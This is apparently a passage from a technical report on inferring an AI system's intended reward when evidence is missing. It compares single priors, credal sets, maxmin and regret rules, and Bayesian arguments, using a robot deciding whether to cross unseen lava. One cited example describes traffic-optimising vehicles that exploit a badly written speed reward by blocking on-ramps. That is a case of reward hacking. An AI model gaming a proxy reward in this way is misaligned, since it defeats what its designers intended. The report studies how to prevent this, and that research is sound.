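# Sets of priors and worst-case reasoning as alternatives to a single prior over rewards

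## Reward inference and sets of priors: the background

Reward inference is the task of working out, from limited evidence, what goal the designer of an AI system had in mind. In the usual Bayesian approach, the system starts with a prior, a single probability distribution over the goals the designer might have, and revises it in light of new evidence. Where evidence is lacking, the system's behaviour depends on the prior alone, and reasonable people can disagree about the prior. Several proposals therefore replace the single prior with a set of priors. The system then chooses actions by their worst case over the set, by the regret they risk, or by rules that leave some options unranked. The idea is older than AI, and economists and statisticians have argued since the 1920s about whether every kind of uncertainty should be expressed as a probability.

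### Designed and intended rewards

A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, or to a whole course of events, with higher numbers for better results. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. If the system knows the dynamics, meaning the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, it can search for the policy with the highest expected total reward. But someone has to write the reward function, since nothing in this set-up supplies it.

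People often write reward functions badly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of an engineer who wants traffic to flow and so rewards vehicles' average speed. Vehicles that optimise this reward may block the highway's on-ramps. The reward the engineer wrote is called the designed reward, or proxy reward. The intended reward captures what she wants, and the system never observes it directly.

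In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a system should treat the designed reward as evidence about the intended one. They argue that a designer checks that her reward produces good behaviour in the training situations she has in mind, so it is informative about what she intends in similar situations and much less informative about the rest. They compare this with conversation, where a listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly models the intended reward as a random variable unknown to the agent and the designed reward as an approximation of it.

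### The inference model

A trajectory $\xi$ is one complete run of the robot, and $\phi(\xi)$ is a list of its features, such as the number of steps taken and the number of grass cells crossed. The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, $w\cdot\phi(\xi)$, so a reward function is specified by a list of weights $w$. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that this simplification remains common because it keeps inference tractable. The designed weights are $\tilde w$, and the intended weights are $w^*$. A robot that follows $\tilde w$ in the training environment produces average feature counts $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$.

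The model's central assumption concerns the designer. She is more likely to write a given reward the better the behaviour it produces in training, where the intended reward is the standard of "better":

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^*\cdot\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w^*)}, \qquad Z(w)=\int \exp\big(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi(v)\big)\,dv .$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how good she is at the job. At zero she writes rewards at random, and as it grows she almost always finds one of the best available. The term $Z$ runs over every reward $v$ she could have written and makes the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule then turns the model around and gives the posterior, the distribution over intended weights after the robot has seen the designed ones:

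$$P(w^*=w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w)}\;P(w).$$

Computing $Z$ exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. The last factor, $P(w)$, is the prior. The model describes how to update the prior but not where it comes from. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the model, requires only that the space of intended rewards have a prior from which the agent can compute an approximate posterior.

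That gap matters most for features the designer never thought about. Suppose the training environment contains no lava. Then the lava count in $\tilde\phi(v)$ is zero for every reward $v$ the designer might have written, and the intended weight on lava drops out of the numerator and out of $Z$ as well. The likelihood has the same value whether the designer loves lava or dreads it. Write $w_L$ for the lava weight and $w_R$ for all the others, and suppose that the prior treats the two as independent. The posterior then factorises:

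$$P(w_L, w_R \mid \tilde w)\;\propto\; L(w_R)\,P(w_R)\,P(w_L),$$

where $L$ is the likelihood. Summing over $w_R$ leaves $P(w_L\mid\tilde w)=P(w_L)$. The posterior on the lava weight equals the prior on it.

The weight the designer gave "lava" makes no difference either, because every weight leads to the same behaviour in training. Adding more training environments without lava doesn't help. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the model to several training environments, with a separate designed reward for each. If none of them contains lava, each likelihood is flat in the lava weight, and so is their product. The likelihood is also flat in the weight of a feature that occurs in training but takes the same value on every trajectory, because its contribution to the numerator cancels with its contribution to $Z$.

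Independence between the reward weights is an assumption. If the prior links the weights, so that a designer who dislikes grass probably dislikes lava too, then evidence about grass shifts the estimate for lava. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper that infers rewards from an expert's behaviour, uses a linked prior for adventure games, where neighbouring states tend to have related rewards. But the link is also part of the prior, and training data without lava cannot confirm that grass is a good guide to lava.

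### The lava example

The running example in this report is a robot that has to reach a target and receives a reward of $-1$ for each step. The safe route takes 8 steps. A shortcut takes 5, but one of them crosses a cell of lava, which did not appear in training. Crossing the lava adds an unknown weight $w$ to the total reward. The safe route is therefore worth $-8$ and the shortcut $-5+w$, so taking the shortcut gains $3+w$. The example simplifies Lavaland, the gridworld in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their inference method together with a cautious planner.

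With a single prior whose mean lava weight is $m$, the expected gain from crossing is $3+m$. The robot crosses exactly when $m$ is above $-3$.

Some standard priors would send the robot across the lava. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution over a symmetric range for a designer who is "completely agnostic", and a Gaussian or more sharply peaked Laplacian centred on zero for problems where most states matter little. Under any of these priors on the lava weight, $m$ is zero and the robot crosses. Under a prior that gives lava a 4 per cent chance of having weight $-100$ and otherwise treats it as harmless, the mean is $-4$ and the robot goes round. If the chance is 2 per cent, the mean is $-2$ and the robot crosses again, yet the training data give no reason to prefer one figure to the other.

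### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

In his classic account, *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics of past cases, as in insurance. He used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that nobody can collect similar cases and count them. Uncertainty about the value a designer places on a terrain she never considered seems to be of this second kind. Later writers speak of Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, when an agent has no grounds to assign precise probabilities.

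Knight's own view supports sets of priors less than the term "Knightian uncertainty" suggests. He held that when only a single isolated case is at stake, the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to conduct, because the person expresses their estimate as a probability and acts on it like any other. He had reservations, chiefly that few decisions are truly isolated, but his view seems to imply that a robot at the edge of its first lava cell should use its best guess.

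Forty years later, Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that the distinction does affect how people act. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
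| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, taking the bet with the known odds both times. No single set of probabilities $r$, $b$ and $y$ for the three colours can explain both choices, because preferring I to II requires $r > b$, while preferring IV to III requires $b+y > r+y$, which means $b > r$. A different attitude to money doesn't explain the choices either, since every bet pays either $100 or nothing, and anyone who prefers more money to less should take the bet that is more likely to win.

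Ellsberg argued that this behaviour is deliberate and orderly, not a mistake, and that people who show it act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms these choices violate, made them himself and stood by them.

The significance of the urn example is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the pattern of choices as robust but far from universal, and cites later experiments in which it was rarer than the textbooks suggest. It also reports a rival explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, that people suspect whoever offers a bet has an advantage. A model that combines this suspicion with ordinary probabilities yields the same choices. Either way, the evidence concerns human behaviour. It shows that a single prior over colours cannot describe a considered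 pattern of choice, but not that a machine ought to choose that way.

### Credal sets

A set of distributions describes the pattern. The set contains every distribution with $r=1/3$, $b$ between 0 and 2/3, and $y=2/3-b$. The lowest expected winnings over the set are about $33 for bet I, nothing for II, $33 for III and $67 for IV. Someone who ranks the bets by these figures prefers I to II and IV to III.

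The philosopher Isaac Levi, who gave credal sets their name, defended them on the grounds that on some evidence "making a numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*). An agent in this position may be clear about its own beliefs but still decline to pick a number, because the evidence doesn't single one out.

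A credal set, then, is a closed convex set $\mathcal P$ of probability distributions that together represent one agent's uncertainty. Convex means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them. Closed means that the set includes its own boundary, so that (with rewards in a bounded range) the extremes in the next definitions exist. For any quantity $f$, such as the total reward of a policy, the lower and upper expectations are

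$$\underline E(f)=\min_{p\in\mathcal P}E_p[f],\qquad \overline E(f)=\max_{p\in\mathcal P}E_p[f].$$

The lower and upper expectations determine each other, since $\overline E(f)=-\underline E(-f)$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* interprets them as prices. The lower expectation is the most the agent would pay for a gamble, and the upper expectation is the least it would sell the gamble for. At prices between them, the agent would neither buy nor sell. With a single prior, the two prices are equal.

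Unlike ordinary expectations, lower expectations are not additive. In the urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a lower expectation of zero, but holding both guarantees a two-thirds chance of winning. In general $\underline E(f+g)\ge\underline E(f)+\underline E(g)$, and the inequality is often strict because the worst cases for $f$ and $g$ can come from different members of the set. This inequality explains much of the appeal and awkwardness of worst-case reasoning.

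When evidence $e$ arrives, the standard procedure is prior-by-prior updating. The agent applies Bayes' rule to each member of the set separately, drops any member that gave the evidence probability zero, and keeps the results:

$$\mathcal P_e=\{\,p(\cdot\mid e) : p\in\mathcal P,\ p(e)>0\,\}.$$

Convexity causes one complication for reward inference, because two events can be independent under each of two distributions but not under their average. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two events are independent under both distributions, and each event has probability 1/3 under one and 2/3 under the other. The even average gives them a joint probability of 5/18, where independence would require 1/4. So even if an agent builds its credal set from priors that treat lava and grass as unrelated, the set will contain averages that relate them, and under those averages the posterior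 on lava does shift after training.

The set as a whole stays put, though. Updating an average of two priors produces an average of the two updated priors, in new proportions. Each of the two keeps its lava distribution unchanged, by the argument from the flat likelihood, so the result is just another average of the same two lava distributions. As long as every prior involved gives the evidence some probability, the range of opinions about lava after training is the range before it. (Belief inertia is a worse problem: there a wide set fails to narrow even when the evidence does bear on the question.)

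If the mean lava weight ranges from $-5$ to $5$ across the set of priors, the expected gain from crossing ranges from $-2$ to $8$. The shortcut is better under some priors and the safe route is better under others, so choosing between them requires a further rule.

### From sets of priors to sets of mean rewards

A set of distributions over reward functions is an unwieldy object. For an important class of problems it reduces to something much simpler.

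Fix a policy $\pi$ and suppose that the dynamics are known. The policy then determines how much of each feature the robot will meet on average; call this list $\mu(\pi)$. Under weights $w$ the policy is worth $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Averaging over $w$ under a distribution $p$ gives

$$E_p[\,w\cdot\mu(\pi)\,]=E_p[w]\cdot\mu(\pi),$$

because $\mu(\pi)$ does not depend on $w$. The expected reward of the policy under $p$ is its reward under the mean of $p$, and the best policy for an agent uncertain about the reward is the best policy for the mean reward.

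Ramachandran and Amir proved this without assuming a short list of features. If $R$ lists the reward of every state, $T^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards, then the policy's value is $(I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R$, which is linear in $R$. They state their theorem for a family of measures of the shortfall from the optimal policy. The linearity argument establishes it for the sum of expected shortfalls, the only case the reduction requires.

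Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from the result. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* plans with the mean reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that such a plan would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve", and plan cautiously instead. The objection has some force, because very different priors can have the same mean. A prior that puts all its probability on a lava weight of $-2$ has the same mean as one that puts 2 per cent on $-100$ and the rest on zero, so an agent that maximises expected reward treats them the same.

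The step from one prior to a set is short. Collect the means of all the members: $C=\{E_p[w]:p\in\mathcal P\}$. This collection is convex, because the mean of an average of two distributions is the same average of their means. And for every policy

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P}E_p[\,w\cdot\mu(\pi)\,]=\min_{c\in C}\;c\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

So for an agent that knows the dynamics and will learn nothing more about the reward, a credal set over reward functions acts as a convex set $C$ of mean reward functions. In the lava example, the credal set reduces to an interval for $m$. Planning for the worst case over a list of candidate reward functions is a special case. If $\mathcal P$ contains every distribution over the list, $C$ consists of the candidates and all their weighted averages, and the minimum is always attained at one of the candidates.

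Regret here compares a policy with the best policy for the true reward, whatever that reward turns out to be. Under a single prior, the expected value of that best policy does not depend on which policy the agent picks. The policy that is best for the mean reward therefore also minimises expected regret, as *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates. With a set of priors, the expected value of the best policy differs from prior to prior and depends on more than the mean reward. The reduction to mean rewards then covers regret only if each prior's benchmark is the best policy for its own mean reward.

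The argument also assumes that $\mu(\pi)$ does not depend on $w$, which fails if the agent can still learn about $w$. Suppose the robot can ask the designer about lava before it chooses a route, at a penalty of 1 in reward. One prior is certain that $w=-4$, and another gives even odds to $w=6$ and $w=-14$. Both have mean $-4$, so without the option to ask, the robot takes the long way round under either prior. Under the first prior, asking only incurs the penalty. Under the second, the answer is $w=6$ half the time and crossing then gains 9, so asking gains 4.5 on average before the penalty. A robot that asks crosses lava only when $w$ is high, so the amount of lava it crosses depends on $w$, and the expectation of the product no longer equals the product of the expectations. The same thing happens if the dynamics are unknown and the prior links them to the reward.

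*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the same distinction. It models a person and a robot who share the person's reward function, which only the person knows. In one example, the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the unknown $\theta$ is the value of a paperclip, with a staple worth $1-\theta$. Once the robot is deployed and gets no more observations, its best choice depends only on the mean of $\theta$. It should make 50 of each if the mean is between 4/9 and 5/9, and otherwise 90 of whichever item has the higher expected value. While the person can still teach the robot, optimal behaviour may depend on the robot's entire belief about $\theta$.

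Other work describes the extra considerations. In *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021), the agent balances present reward against learning about the true reward and keeping its options open. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), the agent has a fixed probability of learning the true reward at each step. The best policy trades average reward against the ability to do well under many reward functions, and that probability determines the balance. Two sets of priors can therefore have the same mean rewards and still call for different behaviour, as the two priors about the lava question do. An agent that expects to learn has to keep the full distributions, not just their means.

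## The case for a single prior

A defender of the single prior can accept that training provides no evidence about lava and that nobody can justify 2 per cent over 4. But the robot still has to go one way or the other. The defender claims that it should choose as if it had settled on one distribution, because agents that choose in other ways waste reward or contradict themselves. Much of the argument depends on two mid-twentieth-century theorems.

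### Savage's axioms

Leonard Savage derived probabilities from preferences. In his *Foundations of Statistics* (1954), an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state of the world. For the robot, the states are the possible lava weights and the acts are the two routes.

Savage proposed seven axioms for a sensible ranking of acts. One requires the agent to rank any two acts, with no cycles in its rankings. Another, the sure-thing principle, says that if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event does not occur, the choice between them should not depend on what those shared consequences are. Four more require, roughly, that the agent's tastes stay the same from state to state, that its view of which event is likelier doesn't change with the prize for a correct bet, that it is not indifferent between all acts, and that the states can be divided finely enough for exact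 comparisons. The last is a technical condition for acts with infinitely many consequences.

An agent that satisfies the axioms ranks acts by expected utility. There is a probability $P$ over states and a utility $u$ over consequences such that

$$f \succeq g \iff E_P[u(f)]\ \ge\ E_P[u(g)].$$

The probability is unique, and the utility is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, so the agent has a single prior even if no one wrote it down.

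The common preferences in Ellsberg's urn problem, I over II and IV over III, violate the sure-thing principle. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and bets III and IV are the same two bets with $100 added on yellow. Someone who prefers I to II should therefore prefer III to IV.

The theorem leaves the content of $P$ open. A robot convinced that the designer likes lava can satisfy the axioms as well as one convinced that she dislikes it. Critics also reject some of the axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Mark Kaplan denies that an agent must rank all options, because being undecided between two options is different from judging them equally good.

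### The complete class theorem

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald asked which policies can be ruled out without assuming a prior. Suppose the world is one of $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$, and let $R(\theta_i,\pi)$ be the expected loss of policy $\pi$ in world $\theta_i$. One policy dominates another if its loss is no higher in any world and lower in at least one. A policy is admissible if no other policy dominates it. A policy is Bayes for a prior $q$ if it minimises the average loss $\sum_i q_i R(\theta_i,\pi)$.

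The theorem requires that the agent can randomise between policies, and that the set of achievable loss lists $(R(\theta_1,\pi),\dots,R(\theta_n,\pi))$ is closed and bounded below. Every admissible policy is then Bayes for some prior. The proof uses the fact that randomising makes the set of loss lists convex. If a policy is admissible, no point in the set has a lower loss in every world, so a plane separates the set from the points that do. The plane's coefficients are non-negative, and rescaled to add up to one they form a prior for which the policy is Bayes. Conversely, a policy that is Bayes for a prior with positive probability on every world is admissible.

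The result is weaker when there are infinitely many worlds. Under suitable conditions on the losses, every admissible rule is either a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules. For example, the sample average, as an estimate of the mean of a Gaussian, is not the Bayes estimate for any proper prior, but it is the limit of the Bayes estimates for wider and wider Gaussian priors.

Suppose that lava has weight $-100$ or $0$. The safe route then has losses $(8,8)$ in the two worlds, and the shortcut has $(105,5)$. A 9-step detour that also avoids the lava has $(9,9)$, so the safe route dominates it. The safe route is Bayes-optimal for any prior that gives the weight $-100$ a probability of 3 per cent or more, and the shortcut is Bayes-optimal for any prior that gives it 3 per cent or less. The theorem therefore rules out the detour but does not help with the choice that matters, which is between the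 safe route and the shortcut.

The theorem also does not rule out the maxmin rule in a single decision. If the credal set puts the chance of harmful lava between 2 and 4 per cent, maxmin sends the robot around the lava, and so does a single prior at 4 per cent. The theorem is more restrictive when a policy covers a series of choices with evidence arriving in between. Unless the whole plan is Bayes for one prior, or a limit of such plans, some other plan dominates it. An agent that reapplies maxmin after each piece of evidence is not guaranteed to meet that condition.

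### Objections to the maxmin rule

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept choices that most economists would call absurd. The examples below come from their 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, and use Ellsberg's colours and a $10 prize.

An agent can take bet III (red or yellow) at once, or pay a few cents to learn whether the ball is yellow and then choose between III and IV (black or yellow). Beforehand, the best plan is to pay and then choose IV, because its lowest expected value across the priors is $6.67, compared with $3.33 for III. But if the ball is not yellow, prior-by-prior updating puts the probability of red between 1/3 and 1, and that of black between 0 and 2/3. Bet III is then worth at least $3.33 and IV may be worth nothing, so the agent switches to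 III, which it could have taken at the start without paying the fee.

An agent that foresees the switch can avoid this loss only by not learning whether the ball is yellow. It can then keep bet IV, so it would pay up to $3.33 to stay ignorant. This is especially awkward for a theory motivated by a lack of information.

A third agent sticks to its original plan whatever it learns. Suppose yellow pays $10 if the agent first spends $3, and nothing otherwise. Paying and then betting on black is worth $3.67 in the worst case, while not paying and betting on red is worth $3.33, so the agent pays. If the price were $4, it would keep its money and bet on red. Once it learns that the ball is not yellow, it faces the same choice whether or not it has paid, between a $10 prize on red and a $10 prize on black. Yet it bets on black if it has paid and on red if it hasn't, which is the sunk-cost error.

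Hanany and Klibanoff propose a repair in which the agent discards any priors that would make it depart from its plan. In this example, the agent that paid drops every prior that gives black a probability below 1/6, and the agent that didn't pay keeps them. As Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out, the two agents would then hold different beliefs given the same evidence.

A Bayesian has none of these problems, because the value of a plan under one prior is the average of its values after each possible announcement. If black is the better choice before the announcement that the ball isn't yellow, it remains the better choice afterwards.

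Al-Najjar and Weinstein do not extend their criticism to minimax regret or to rules that leave options unranked. *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, a reply, holds that many of their arguments fail against newer models of ambiguity. Nehring, also replying, agrees that the ambiguity literature fails to explain Ellsberg's choices as rational, but says that the proper aim is robustness and that robust choice may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

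Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices by suggesting that people bring their suspicion of rigged bets into laboratories where nobody is rigging them. Suppose the proprietor did fill the urn after deciding which pair of bets to offer. Against someone tempted by black, he would leave out the black balls, so red would win a third of the time and black would never win. Against someone tempted by red or yellow, he would leave out the yellow balls, so that bet would win a third of the time and black or yellow would win two thirds of the time. Bet I would be the right choice from the first pair and IV from the second. The inequalities $r>b$ and $b>r$ would be consistent because they would describe different urns.

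This explanation makes caution appropriate when an opponent gains from the agent's loss. It gives the robot no reason to avoid lava, since nobody chose the lava weight to make it lose. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve studied how people behave when the odds are fair. They found that the assumption that people treat the unknown colours as equally likely predicted choices substantially better than rival theories did. Contrary to their expectations, ambiguity aversion appeared only as a secondary effect.

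In *Knightian uncertainty*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2014) disputes that maxmin is a cautious rule. In his Game of Drawers, a player faces one of two boxes, without being told how likely each is, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,300 (average $3) | win $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,500 (average $5) | win $10 |

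In the worst case, A pays an average of $3 and B pays $2. A maxmin player who cares only about average winnings opens A and loses $1,000 ninety-nine times out of a hundred. A Bayesian who also cares only about average winnings opens B, unless she is more than five-sixths sure of facing box 1. Soares concludes that the rule protects the agent against one part of her uncertainty but lets her gamble freely with the rest, and that the line between the two parts is arbitrary.

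The example depends on valuing every dollar equally. A maxmin player whose utilities reflected how bad a $1,000 loss would be for them would open B too. So the game shows that maxmin doesn't replace caution about ordinary risks, but not that the rule is wrong about ambiguous ones.

In Soares's second example, a tennis match is over and one player was far better than the other, but the agent doesn't know which. If its set of probabilities for each player having won is as wide as possible, from 0 to 1, it will refuse a bet on either player even at a billion to one. Soares also objects that maxmin treats imprecision in the agent's beliefs as if it were a hostile feature of the world. He says a Bayesian will be as paranoid as anyone when there really is an adversary.

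### Uncertainty about which credence is right

The philosophical argument for sets of priors is that vague evidence calls for vague belief. In *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, Carr (2019) accepts that some evidence is vague but proposes that the agent keep a precise credence (degree of belief) and be uncertain whether it is the one its evidence supports.

Carr reaches this view by trying to repair the opposing one. A set of probabilities has a sharp boundary, and its placement looks as arbitrary as the choice of a single number. A natural remedy is to let membership come in degrees, giving more weight to probabilities that fit the evidence better. But an ideally rational agent already has opinions about which probabilities fit the evidence, and Carr argues that the weights just are those opinions. The weights also yield a weighted average, and an agent that maximises expected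 utility under that average escapes Adam Elga's betting argument against sets and no longer needs the set.

The proposal also answers a complaint by the philosopher James Joyce about false precision. An agent with a uniform prior over a coin's unknown bias gives fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses a probability of 17/101, which is 1/606 greater than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce asks whether anyone's evidence could justify preferring a bet on the coin to a bet on the die. Carr replies that an agent can have this credence and still doubt that its evidence justifies it.

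Her view doesn't identify the right credence, and she says identifying one would undermine the view. On what she calls the most conservative version, the agent acts on the credence it has. A robot that follows her advice can be properly modest about its 2 per cent credence, but it still crosses the lava.

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, adds an argument from accuracy. Suppose a numerical score measures how close a belief is to the truth. As a precise credence in heads rises from 0 to 1, its score if the coin lands heads rises continuously from the minimum to the maximum. For any set of credences, some precise credence therefore has the same score as the set if the coin lands heads. The two must also score the same on tails, because otherwise one would match the other on heads and beat it on tails, which Schoenfield's conditions on the score forbid.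 The precise credence is then as accurate as the set however the coin lands, so accuracy alone cannot require the set. A defender of sets can answer that they have advantages other than accuracy.

### Remedies for a doubtful prior

Someone who accepts all this may still distrust the number they wrote down. One remedy is a hierarchical prior, which is a prior over priors. If $\lambda$ gives weights to the candidate priors, then for any quantity $f$

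$$\sum_p \lambda(p)\,E_p[f]=E_{\bar p}[f],\qquad \bar p=\sum_p\lambda(p)\,p .$$

For an immediate choice the hierarchy collapses to the single prior $\bar p$.

In the lava example, suppose that an unfamiliar terrain has a reward weight of $-100$ with some chance and is otherwise harmless. The robot considers three candidates for that chance, 1, 2 and 10 per cent, and gives them probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 per cent. The average chance is 3.2 per cent, so the terrain's mean reward weight is $-3.2$ and the robot goes round. It would have crossed if it had used either of the first two candidates alone, and together they have 80 per cent of the probability. If the probabilities were instead 45, 45 and 10 per cent, the average chance would be 2.35 per cent and the robot would cross.

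The hierarchy matters more for learning. Suppose the designer reveals her view of other unfamiliar terrains, and the robot assumes that the same unknown chance of harm applies to them all. After one harmful terrain, Bayes' rule raises the estimate for lava from 3.2 to 6.9 per cent. After ten harmless ones instead, the estimate falls to 2.3 per cent and the robot crosses. If the robot had given each terrain an independent 3.2 per cent chance of harm, neither record would have changed its estimate for lava. But the assumption that lava resembles the other terrains is part of the prior, as are the weights of 40, 40 and 20 per cent.

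The maximum entropy rule chooses the prior with the highest entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, among those that satisfy whatever constraints the agent can defend. If the only constraint is that the lava weight lies in some interval, the rule gives the uniform distribution. The mean weight is then zero for the interval from $-10$ to $10$, so the robot crosses the lava, but $-45$ for the interval from $-100$ to $10$, so it goes around. If the agent also fixes the mean, that constraint alone determines the route.

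Whether a prior spreads probability evenly also depends on the scale used. Suppose the robot is sure that lava does harm, with a penalty between 0.1 and 10. A uniform distribution over the penalty has a mean of 5.05, so the robot goes around the lava. A uniform distribution over the logarithm of the penalty gives a mean penalty of about 2.15, so the robot crosses it.

Soares accounts for caution in the utilities. He would give up a dollar of expected winnings to avoid the risk of having to pay $898, but he would take the same gamble if the amounts were in units of utility, because the utilities would already include the pain of losing.

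For example, the robot could maximise the expectation of a curved function of total reward, such as $u(x)=-e^{-ax}$, where a larger $a$ means more caution. Under the prior that gives lava a 2 per cent chance of weight $-100$, the robot goes round the lava with $a=0.01$ but still crosses it with $a=0.005$. If it were certain that the weight was $-2$, it would cross whatever the value of $a$. With a curved utility, the robot can therefore act differently under two priors with the same mean.

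The intended reward already includes how much the designer minds a disaster, so on Soares's account of utility, applying a risk-averse curve to that reward counts her caution twice. The caution then has to come from the prior, as more probability on very negative weights for lava, and nobody knew how to set that probability.

### Averaging over every reward that fits the evidence

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, apply the single-prior approach to agents that learn from demonstrations. An expert acts in one environment, and the agent must then act in another, with different dynamics or extra constraints. The feasible set $F$ contains every reward function that could explain the expert's behaviour. These functions fit the demonstrations equally well but can lead to different policies in the new environment.

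Let $V^\pi(r)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in the new environment under reward $r$, and let $\omega(r)$ be the weight on that reward. The agent minimises its average shortfall from the best policy:

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\min_{\pi'}\int_F \omega(r)\Big(\max_\pi V^\pi(r)-V^{\pi'}(r)\Big)\,dr .$$

As with any single prior, this amounts to planning with the mean reward, which here is the weighted centroid of the feasible set $F$, proportional to $\int_F \omega(r)\,r\,dr$.

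Lazzati and Metelli prefer the average to the worst case partly because of a small example in which the worst-case criterion ranks all policies equal. The expert picks one of three actions, and the actions lead to different states in the new environment. One reward function that fits the demonstrations gives zero reward for any action in the first state and $k$ in every other state. Under it, an agent that repeats the expert's action in the new environment gets nothing, while the best policy gets $\gamma k/(1-\gamma)$. Another reward function that fits gives $k$ at every step to an agent that keeps repeating the expert's action. Any policy that takes that action with probability $\alpha<1$ then falls short of the best policy by $(1-\alpha)k/(1-\gamma)$. Since $k$ can be arbitrarily large, every policy has an infinite worst-case shortfall.

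The proof covers one example and concerns worst-case regret. The same problem arises with lava if its weight $w$ is unbounded, because crossing risks unlimited regret if $w$ is very negative, and going round risks it if $w$ is very positive. A robot that maximises its worst-case reward avoids this problem, because the safe route guarantees $-8$. Restricting rewards to a bounded range makes the regrets finite, but Lazzati and Metelli observe that it is unclear what bias a particular range introduces.

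The average also needs a bounded range, as well as a choice of $\omega$. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior, which makes every reward between $-1$ and $1$ equally likely, but this prior still favours some policies over others. Lazzati and Metelli show this in an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. If the prior treated these policies equally, each would be optimal for a quarter of the rewards. As the discount factor approaches 1, one of them is optimal for only a sixth.

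Lazzati and Metelli replace this prior with one that is uniform over rewards whose value functions, and whose penalties for departing from the best action, stay within set bounds. In the expert's environment, this gives equal probability to every policy the expert might have shown. The probabilities may be unequal in a different environment, so treating rewards equally is different from treating policies equally in a particular environment. Lazzati and Metelli use their distribution as a mathematical device for reaching a decision and don't claim that the expert's reward came from it.

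With this prior, the centroid has a simple formula. If the expert acts optimally and deterministically, the centroid, after rescaling, assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visited and 0 to any other action there. If the expert sometimes errs but chooses better actions with higher probability, the reward of an action is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and that of the expert's most likely action. This second formula requires demonstrations that cover every state. When the expert is optimal, a few demonstrations can be enough. For example, if the expert visits 20 states, reaches each in at least half of its runs, and each run is at least as long as the total number of states, twelve demonstrations recover the centroid exactly with 95 per cent probability.

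In simulations on ten-by-ten grids, the new environment reversed the direction of every movement. The resulting policies favoured repeating the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited, much like a policy built to imitate the expert's pattern of visits. They differed mainly in that the centroid gave all visited states equal weight, while the imitation policy gave more weight to states the expert visited often. The simulations illustrate this behaviour but do not measure how well it performs under the expert's true reward.

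For states that the expert never visited, the algorithm for optimal experts assigns every action a reward of $1/A$, where $A$ is the number of actions. The grids have five actions, so this reward is 0.2. Any action in an unvisited state is therefore worth more than a departure from the expert's choice in a visited one. A lava cell absent from the demonstrations gets the same 0.2, whether the expert would have liked or disliked lava.

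## The case for planning against the worst case

A robot with no evidence about lava does not have to settle on one prior. It can keep every prior it is unable to rule out and judge each policy by the one under which that policy does worst. The maxmin rule tells it to choose the policy whose lower expectation of reward is highest:

$$\pi^\star\in\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P}\,E_p[\,w\cdot\mu(\pi)\,].$$

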